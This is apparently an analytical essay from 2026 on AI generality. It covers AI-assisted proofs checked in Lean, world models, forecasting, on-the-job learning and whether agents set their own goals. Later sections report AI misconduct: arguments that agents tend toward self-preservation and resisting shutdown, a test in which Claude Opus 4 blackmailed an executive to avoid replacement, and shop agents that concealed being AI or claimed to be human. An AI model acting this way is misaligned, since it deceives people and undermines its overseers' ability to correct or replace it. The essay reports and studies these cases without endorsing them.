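*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". An older argument that settles a related problem depends on a property called multiplicity, which whole numbers seem to lack. The pair tried replacing it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed making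 the chain's length the square root of the length of the sum they were studying, which Alpöge expected would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

| Result | How the proof was found | What Lean checked |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | By an OpenAI model | The theorem in every dimension |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (false) | By models at OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | For OpenAI, a slightly weaker theorem that is still enough |
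| Riemann hypothesis | By Alpöge and Claude, over several months | The standard statement, with several independent checkers |

### What a computer check covers

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, but it doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. A careless or dishonest author could redefine "prime" thousands of lines into the code and prove something trivial.

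For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) closes this gap in four steps. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines of code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in Lean itself. The communities declared "full confidence" one day after the release.

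The checks on the proofs refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis were less straightforward. Szeider found that OpenAI's Lean theorem gives a weaker bound than its paper, though one that still refutes the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Lean still checked the logic mechanically, so the headline overstates the problem. The models only judged whether the code and the paper agree. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

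However, a Lean proof does not always match the paper it accompanies. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written argument. Successfully checking that Lean proof therefore does not show whether the written argument is right.

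A checked proof can also be impossible to read. Alpöge released no written version of his, and said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that he was joking and put the length at about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). OpenAI accepts a similar limitation for its own manuscripts. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls them "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Two of the three experts who agreed to lead the work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped to propose the hypothesis.

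### What remains of the pattern-matching objection

For years critics have said that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) is the best-known recent version of this criticism. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

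Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds of model failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

The test itself caused some of these failures. Alex Lawsen, an AI researcher, pointed out that a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi needs 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out, and that the same models could write a short program that printed the solution. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, and models lost marks for failing to solve them. But his reply doesn't explain why one model managed about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and only about four in a small, solvable river crossing. The Tower of Hanoi is all over the internet, so the model had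 evidently read about it often.

A year and a half later, the strongest version of the objection, that models can only reproduce what they were trained on, no longer holds. A model has since proved the local smoothing conjecture, which no one had proved before.

A milder version is that AI systems can produce new results, but only by recombining known techniques. Marcus and his co-authors cited the mathematician Terence Tao as saying this about earlier AI solutions. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) wrote in November that, as far as he had heard, the Riemann proof had introduced no new techniques. Alpöge's account suggests that it did, and mathematicians will probably need a long time to work through the code and decide. But human mathematicians also build most proofs from existing techniques, and if recombination is enough to prove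 the Riemann hypothesis, then saying that a system "only" recombines tells us little about what it can't do.

Marcus also argues that AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, and that AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. He is probably right about this proof. Anthropic had earlier set Claude to work on the hypothesis, and Claude found a new partial result but did not settle the question. The argument fails as a general claim about AI, because AI found the core algorithm against the Exponential Time Hypothesis without such guidance. But AI can't yet succeed on demand. For example, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and in October announced solutions or progress on more than 370, according to Mowshowitz's earlier post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

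Marcus's best argument is that these successes may not carry over to other fields. Alpöge and Claude had Lean to check their work and Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics to build on. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. The training method is also harder to apply in such fields, because no program can reliably mark a negotiation or a business strategy. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which didn't generalise. The comparison is unfair, because Claude can also write software and draft contracts, but Marcus may well be right that getting better at proofs does little to improve its contracts.

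Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws nearly the same boundary and finds it alarming. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which includes making better AI. He also observes that people could once wonder whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis, however, was the problem people had most often named in advance.

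### Predicting words and predicting consequences

An LLM's basic training consists of predicting the next token in a text. Given "The glass fell off the table and", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training penalises it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance receives a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 5% receives 3.0. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models beat people at next-token prediction. The skill has almost no use by itself, so its importance depends on what a model has to learn to do it well.

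An agent needs to predict the effects of its actions. Before it deletes an old table from a company's database, for example, it should foresee that this would break the invoicing program, which still reads the table. A system that can make such predictions has a world model, an internal representation from which it can work out what would happen next or if it acted differently. A good world model lets the system test a plan and find mistakes before they do any damage.

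Researchers disagree about whether LLMs have world models. The best-known evidence in favour comes from Othello, a board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network only on lists of moves, and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's next moves changed to fit the new position.

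The best evidence that a network can predict well without learning an accurate model of the world comes from a study of New York taxi routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network on taxi directions until nearly every route it gave was valid. But when they reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, they found streets that don't exist, some running over others at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets cut the network's accuracy from almost 100% to 67%.

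Both studies used small networks trained on one task, so neither establishes what large models have learned. Together they show that a network's internal model can work well in familiar conditions but fail when something changes. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in LLMs, which often take in a new fact without updating related beliefs. An LLM making a plan might be told that a supplier has gone bankrupt and still schedule a delivery from it later in the plan.

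Yann LeCun, who denies that even people have general intelligence, thinks predicting words is the wrong foundation. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by eye as the largest LLMs have by reading. But predicting every pixel of a video would be hopeless, because nobody can know how each leaf on a tree will move. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), works differently:

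1. One network turns each video frame into a compact summary that should keep what matters, such as where the cup is, and drop what can't be predicted.
2. Another network learns to predict the summary of missing or later parts of the video.
3. To control a robot, a version of the second network also receives each possible action, and predicts the summary that would follow.
4. The robot compares these predictions with the summary of a picture of the goal, takes the action that should bring it closest, and repeats the process.

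Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere, in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This is good evidence that predicting summaries teaches a model something useful about physical objects, but very little evidence that the method could plan a week's work.

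GPT-6 Astra, an LLM, has built world models of another kind. While playing ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, it wrote down each game's rules in its own notation and used them to plan. Marcus, who has argued for almost a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models like these, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though he added that the key question is how robust the ability is. The result makes it hard to maintain that LLMs can't form world models at all. But the games are small and their rules never change, and LeCun's doubts were mostly about the physical world.

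### Forecasting events

Forecasting whether a war will end or a drug will win approval requires a different skill, because the forecaster usually has incomplete information and can't run an experiment to find out. A system that forecasts well could help a government decide how much vaccine to order, or help a company decide where to build a factory.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, for a score of 0.18. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

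Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% expects a score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for saying 100% to sound confident and 0.25 for saying 50% to play safe.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so a model can't have memorised them. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records, scored 0.081 after an adjustment for difficulty (lower is better). The best LLM, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and the leading models had overtaken the general public. The gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 is small, roughly that between a forecaster who always gave the correct outcome a 72% chance and one who always gave it 68%. Some of the questions come from prediction markets,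 and some versions of the test show the model the market's estimate, which it can copy.

Tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus have had similar results. In the second quarter of 2025, its professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the best bots. That summer, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in a separate contest with more than 500 entrants.

The institute projected that LLMs would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. AI has improved very quickly since those results, so they are poor evidence that the best human forecasters are still ahead.

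Almost no one expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved so soon. Just before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected a resolution around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected it somewhat earlier. Asked how likely a resolution was within a 40-day window, Claude said 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Its Brier score was 0.999, almost the worst possible. One miss proves little, since events with a one in 2,000 chance do sometimes happen. But Claude also overlooked that someone had a reason to ask, a clue that a shrewd person might have caught.

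### Why a model doesn't learn from its work

A new employee often creates more work than she does in her first week, but after a year she is hard to replace because she has learned things like which customers pay late and which of the manager's deadlines are firm. An AI that learned this way could learn to do a job that nobody had fully described to it.

Current models mostly don't learn on the job, because their weights stay fixed once developers release them. This is partly because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so new training can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network with a single weight might do one task best when the weight is 1 and another when it is 3. Training on the second task moves the weight towards 3 and ruins performance on the first. Real networks have far more weights, but the same conflict still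 occurs.

Developers also have commercial and safety reasons not to let a model keep learning after release. Serving one set of weights to millions of customers is cheaper than keeping a separate copy for each. If the shared model learned from all its customers, it could reveal one firm's secrets to another. Developers also test a model for safety before release, and the results might no longer apply if the model kept changing afterwards.

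Software therefore supplies a substitute for memory. The model can use anything in its context, the text it reads before responding, which can include a project's whole history. When the history grows too long, the software summarises it, or has the model write notes and later searches them for relevant passages. In their August 2026 survey, Akinrele and colleagues found that such methods had substantially increased how much systems retain, but that memory was still "largely external to the model".

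The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that LLMs' inability to learn on the job is the main obstacle to their replacing office workers. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. No instructions, however good, would let a student play well on the first try. Patel had spent many hours trying to get LLMs to help with his podcast. He found their work passable, but he couldn't coach them to improve as he would a person.

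Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel that September that the problem is more fundamental. He argued that an LLM learns what people would say, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts throughout its life. Sutton thinks an agent that learned continually like this would need no separate training phase. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a message in which he praised Marcus for making the case about the limitations of LLMs before others did. But the two want very different remedies. Marcus favours systems with several specialised parts, including symbolic ones, while Sutton has argued for decades that general learning methods beat whatever structure people build in.

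Patel is probably right about long roles, but the Remote Labor Index suggests that memory is not the only major gap. Its median project takes a professional less than two working days, so it requires little memory from one month to the next. Even so, the best system in November 2026 failed at more than half of the projects.

One way companies have made progress is by making models much better at keeping notes. One sign of this is the steep rise in scores under ARC Prize's standard harness, where a model keeps only its own notes, though better reasoning must account for much of the rise. But ARC Prize's games last hours at most, whereas a job lasts years. Notes can also become outdated, as OpenAI found when guides its staff had written for earlier models made Astra perform worse.

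The other approach is to update the shared weights often. The company behind the coding tool Cursor did this in 2025 with the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It retrained the model several times a day on which suggestions people accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 28% more often. The model does learn from work this way, but it learns what programmers in general like. Frequent retraining suits a product that gets a huge number of quick, clear reactions, and would do much less for an assistant that receives one complaint a month from one client.

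None of this yet amounts to an AI that gets better at a job by doing it. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that after a month of working for customers, an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, with no upgrade to its underlying model. That would be a good test, but showing that learning caused the improvement would also require giving the same tasks to a copy of the agent with its memory wiped. If the agent's failure rate fell from 20% to 10% while the copy's stayed at 20%, the agent would have done what Patel says LLMs can't do, even if its weights never changed.

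### Ten tasks fixed in advance

Critics and enthusiasts often accuse each other of choosing the test after seeing the result. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, avoided this by writing down ten tasks on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of generality. In shortened form, the AI must:

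1. watch a new film, follow its twists and describe the characters' motives
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description
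7. write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction
8. write Oscar-quality screenplays
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-quality scientific discoveries
10. turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Ten separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is fine. A panel of judges has broad discretion. The list includes no physical work.

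If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, while Marcus risks $2,000, so the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91%. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. On 3 September 2026, the day Astra came out, he wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

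That was his own count rather than a ruling by the judges, and he made it before the autumn's proofs. The case for three of the tasks is now much stronger. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth task, although those games are far simpler than most commercial ones. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a plausible candidate for the ninth, but the Riemann proof probably involved too much human help to qualify.

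The tenth task looks closest to being achieved. The agreed standard is success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only results that existing libraries contain or can be extended to cover with a little extra reading. AI now writes enormous Lean proofs, but a mismatch like the one in the Navier–Stokes case would fail this task, because the code has to follow the written argument.

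If the judges accepted all three, Brundage would still need five of the remaining seven. AI may already be able to follow a film or write an accurate obituary, and testing that doesn't require a new scientific idea. But if AI could write neither the Pulitzer-quality books nor the Oscar-quality screenplays, he would reach eight only if it succeeded at all five of the others, including 10,000 lines of reliably bug-free code.

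## Whether a general system must set its own goals

A person sets every one of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, so an AI could succeed at all of them without starting anything itself. Some people think such a system would still lack something essential to general intelligence, while others think a system that waits for instructions could be as intelligent as anyone. They often misunderstand each other because people use "setting goals" for four different abilities.

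### Four abilities that people call goal-setting

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to run a shop.

| Ability | What the shop agent does |
|---|---|
| Pursuing a given goal | The owner says to sell 200 candles by Friday, and the agent keeps working until they are gone |
| Choosing subgoals | The owner says only to make a profit, and the agent decides to hire a clerk and stock books |
| Inferring an unstated goal | The owner never mentioned the neighbours, but the agent turns down a cheap 4 a.m. delivery because it works out that the owner wants to stay on good terms with them |
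| Originating a final goal | The agent decides that the street needs a free reading room and runs one at a loss, though nobody asked for it or wants it |

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, while a subgoal serves some other goal. The two can look the same from outside, since an agent might open a reading room either as a final goal or to attract customers. The owner could tell which by cancelling the original goal of making a profit. An agent that wanted customers would then close the room, while one that had made the room a final goal would try to keep it open.

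A goal is a system's own, in the sense used here, if the system pursues it neither because it was instructed to nor because it guessed that somebody wanted it to. Such a goal would still come from the system's training, just as people's goals come from evolution, upbringing and the people around them.

Researchers who measure agents tend to run these abilities together. *Defining AI Agents* separates autonomy from goal-directed behaviour, but the latter still includes forming objectives as well as understanding and achieving them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, is more detailed:

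- Level 1 is pursuing a single goal directly.
- Level 2 is pursuing a single goal through a complicated sequence of actions. AlphaGo is here.
- Level 3 is breaking a complex goal into subgoals. ChatGPT-3.5 is here.
- Level 4 is balancing and ordering many subgoals, some of them hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Waymo's cars are here.
- Level 5 adds generating new goals without limit and interpreting vague ones.

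The first four levels cover pursuing goals and choosing subgoals. The fifth combines inferring a goal with originating one, but a system can do the first without the second. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. OpenAI chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often Astra does this. Still, noticing that a goal is incomplete and working out how to win ARC-AGI-3's unexplained games are both part of inferring what someone wants, and a system can do both without wanting anything of its own.

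### An oracle that waits for questions

Chen and colleagues, who argued in Nature that LLMs already have general intelligence, accept that today's models don't form independent goals or act unprompted. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they say that even coding agents usually wait for a user to assign a task. But they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

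Will Conner, the reader who quoted the passage, thinks it needs much more argument. He finds it plausible that any generally intelligent system, biological or not, must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues reply that we shouldn't conflate intelligence and autonomy just because people have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner points out that neither remark shows that general intelligence is possible without autonomy.

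Marcus and his co-authors treat autonomy as part of the concept of AGI. They count "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards for AGI, and object that LLMs "lack persistent goals" and rely on people to formulate their tasks. They say the concept was meant to capture flexible, "self-directed" competence.

The history only partly supports them. Goertzel and Pennachin called for autonomous self-control in their 2007 preface. But Marcus and his co-authors also cite Legg and Hutter's definition, under which even the ideal agent, AIXI, never chooses its goals. The early literature therefore gives good support for requiring a system to pursue goals without supervision, but much less for requiring it to set its own.

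This dispute is about more than a word, because a system that only answers questions can do less than one that acts unprompted. If the shop's freezer fails at two in the morning, an oracle could explain exactly how to save the ice cream, but nobody is awake to ask. However, a very simple program could close much of the gap by asking the oracle every ten minutes whether anything is wrong and what to do next, then carrying out the answer. If the answers are good enough, the oracle and the program together will run the shop.

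The remaining question is whether the answers stay consistent. An oracle that recommends a cheap bookshop on Monday and an expensive candle shop on Tuesday will ruin the business, even if each answer was sensible. This makes "persistent goals" the most substantial part of Marcus's complaint. Anyone can test whether a system pursues a goal and keeps track of its subgoals over months.

The dispute over final goals is much closer to a dispute about a word. Neither side names a job that a system would fail at just because its final goals came from someone else. For example, a human manager who doesn't care about candles can run a candle shop very well.

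### Tools and agents

A related argument about what people should build is older than LLMs. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which expected advanced AI to be an agent with goals, and proposed "tool AI" as an alternative. Both kinds of system use the available data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, plans routes far better than most people can, but the driver decides whether to follow them.

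Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the organisation, replied that a person may be unable to check a plan made by a much cleverer system. A plan to cure a disease could have thousands of effects, and a tool that summarised them would have to work out which ones people care about. This requires inferring an unstated goal, so a useful tool needs at least one of the four abilities that tool AI seemed to avoid.

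Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tool AIs anyway. The first is speed. A shop whose AI changes prices immediately will do better than a rival whose AI recommends changes and waits for the owner to read them. In some businesses, such as high-frequency trading, people are too slow to review each decision.

The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose an AI has ten sales attempts to find the most that customers will pay for a candle, which is the same for every customer and lies somewhere between $0 and $100. If someone else picks the ten prices at random, the results will narrow the answer to a range of about $17 on average. If the AI picks each price itself, it can try $50, then $25 or $75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. After ten attempts the range is about 10 cents. Branwen applies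 the same point to a system's own workings, arguing that a system that can choose which data to study, which calculations to run and which programs to call should become more capable than one that can't.

He was right that people would build agents. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI in real businesses, announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a whole organisation to AI agents. Whether agents outperform tools depends on the job, because an agent's speed also applies to its mistakes.

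Both of Branwen's arguments are about agents that pursue given goals and choose their own subgoals. A shop owner gains from an AI that can decide what prices to charge, but gains nothing from one that chooses its own final goals. Competition therefore pushes developers to build AIs that choose subgoals, and gives them little reason to deliberately build ones that choose their final goals.

### Why different goals can lead to the same subgoals

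An AI with only the goals people gave it could still cause serious trouble. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that systems with very different final goals would tend to adopt similar subgoals. An agent told to make a shop profitable and an agent told to shorten hospital waiting lists both need money and computing power. Both will fail at their original tasks if someone switches them off too early or gives them a different goal. Bostrom's list of these convergent subgoals includes self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources.

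Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes has a random and independent value to the agent, each is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore the better choice for three out of four possible goals. If the agent could choose among 99 outcomes by staying on, staying on would be better for 99 out of 100 possible goals.

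The weak point is the assumption that goals are random. Developers choose goals and train for them, and many goals give a system no reason to resist being switched off. An agent asked to total yesterday's receipts, for example, gains nothing from still running next week. Even with randomly chosen desires, J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) found a narrower effect than Bostrom's list suggests. It found a bias toward keeping one's desires, keeping options open and leaving less to chance, but none toward the other items on the list.

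Experiments provide some evidence that models can choose alarming subgoals. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had models manage the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that day, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

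Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* describes a milder case from a real business. An agent called Luna, which was hiring staff for a shop in San Francisco, did not tell some candidates that it was an AI because it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them. Luna's only goal was to open a shop and make it profitable. It chose concealment as a subgoal and did not need a final goal of its own to do so.

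### A capable system without goals

Yoshua Bengio thinks that developers should avoid this problem by building systems that don't pursue goals at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and a dozen colleagues argue that current training methods encourage goals in two ways. Models learn to imitate people, who want things, and then learn to act in ways that earn approval or reward. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would only explain and predict. It would have two parts:

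1. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, each with a probability.
2. An inference system answers questions by combining what those theories predict, weighted by their probabilities.

The Scientist AI could, for example, check an ordinary agent's proposed actions. Suppose the shop agent proposes to buy a cheap brand of heater. Under a theory with 90% probability, the risk of a fire is 0.1%, and under another with 10% probability, it is 30%. The purchase would look safe under the most likely theory alone. But the average risk, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 3.1%, so the Scientist AI would block the purchase if the owner had set a limit of 1%.

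This treats Chen and colleagues' oracle as something to build. If the oracle worked, it would show that a system can reason at a very high level without pursuing any goal, whether its own or one given by someone else.

The most obvious objection is that, as with the timer, people could use a Scientist AI to pursue a goal. Anyone with access could ask it which action would most increase the shop's profit, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues can make the core system safer, but the safety of the whole depends on who is allowed to build what around it.

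Branwen's argument about learning is also a problem for a system that never acts. Such a system has to learn from whatever data arrives, which can be a very slow way to find out what causes what. Bengio and colleagues would have their system help people design experiments. That recovers much of the benefit of acting in fields where experiments are slow anyway, such as medicine, but less where an agent could run thousands an hour.

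A system that only makes predictions can still act on the world through them. If a trusted system predicts that a shop will fail, the shop's suppliers may refuse it credit and cause it to fail. Training that rewards accurate predictions could therefore favour self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues propose having the system predict what would happen if its answer had no influence. This seems like the right kind of solution, though it will be hard to verify that a large trained network works that way.

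### Systems that invent goals to learn from

Other researchers want systems to set their own goals because they think broad ability depends on it. Children at play make up things to try, like stacking cups or jumping over a crack in the pavement, and they learn a lot from it. Colas, Karch and colleagues call a system that sets its own goals autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Their survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes agents that invent goals, choose among them, practise, and judge for themselves whether they succeeded.

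The agent needs a way to choose, since most goals it could invent are trivial or impossible. One popular rule is to prefer goals on which its success rate is changing fastest. Suppose an agent is practising three things:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a ball | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Lift the table | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

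It should practise stacking. When stacking becomes easy, progress will stop and the rule will send it to something else.

In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), Colas and colleagues tested an agent called IMAGINE in a simple simulated playground. A simulated partner described what the agent had just done, and the agent recombined the words to make new goals. For example, after hearing about growing animals, it could set itself the goal of growing a plant. Animals in this world grow when given food or water, but plants grow only when given water. Agents that practised imagined goals learned to bring the plants water, and explored more than agents that practised only the goals they had heard.

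These agents come closer to originating goals than an LLM that acts only when prompted. But their designers wrote the rule for which goals are worth practising, so each invented goal is arguably a subgoal of "keep learning". One can reply that children got their curiosity from evolution in much the same way, and we still say that a child's games are her own. That reply seems fair, but it means that the line between choosing subgoals and originating final goals depends partly on how far back one traces a goal's history.

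Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a stronger claim in the title of *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. Suppose the observer has seen the first t things the system produced and tries to predict the T-th.

- The output is novel if, for a fixed t, the observer's predictions get worse as T gets larger.
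- It is learnable if, for a fixed T, the predictions improve as t gets larger.

Hughes and colleagues argue that to go beyond what people know, a system has to keep producing things that are surprising and that people can learn from. Television static doesn't meet this requirement because studying it never helps anyone predict it, and neither does a machine that prints the same poem forever, because it soon stops being surprising. The history of science does, since nobody in 1800 could have predicted the physics of 1950, but a student who works through what came between can follow it. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data will run out of surprises for an observer who studies it long enough.

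This argument about discovery is persuasive, but it doesn't show that a general system needs its own final goals. Hughes and colleagues cite AlphaGo as an example of an open-ended system, though a narrow one. It kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from, while pursuing one goal that DeepMind had fixed.

Goal-setting matters most in research, because scientists have to decide which questions are worth asking. People chose the roughly 4,000 mathematics problems that OpenAI gave its model in 2026. An AI that came up with the next 4,000 good problems itself would have an ability that no list of set problems can test. But it might still be pursuing a goal that a person gave it, such as advancing mathematics.

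### Agents that ran real shops

The shop in the four examples has a real counterpart. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

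Claudius lost money in the first phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better software for tracking customers and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

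Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to set targets and enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled refunds. Some nights the two models stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Nobody had asked them to, but transcendence was hardly a goal of theirs, since they did nothing to bring it about and firmer instructions eventually stopped the messages.

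Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes happened because the models were trained to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions as a friend who wants to be nice would. If so, Claudius's problem was in pursuing the goal it was given, because its trained helpfulness kept conflicting with the goal of making a profit.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to full-size businesses. It took a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a payment card and internet access. Luna had to decide how to make the shop profitable, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired people. In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 for a café.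 The company told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating.

Fortune (2026) provides strong evidence that agents can choose sensible subgoals from a very short instruction. It describes a lead agent that splits the work among other agents responsible for purchasing, logistics and customers. The lead agent also interviewed applicants for a barista job by phone and made offers. People do the physical work.

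The agents were much worse at managing their subgoals over time. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, treats the episode as an example of how agents struggle to act without a direct prompt.

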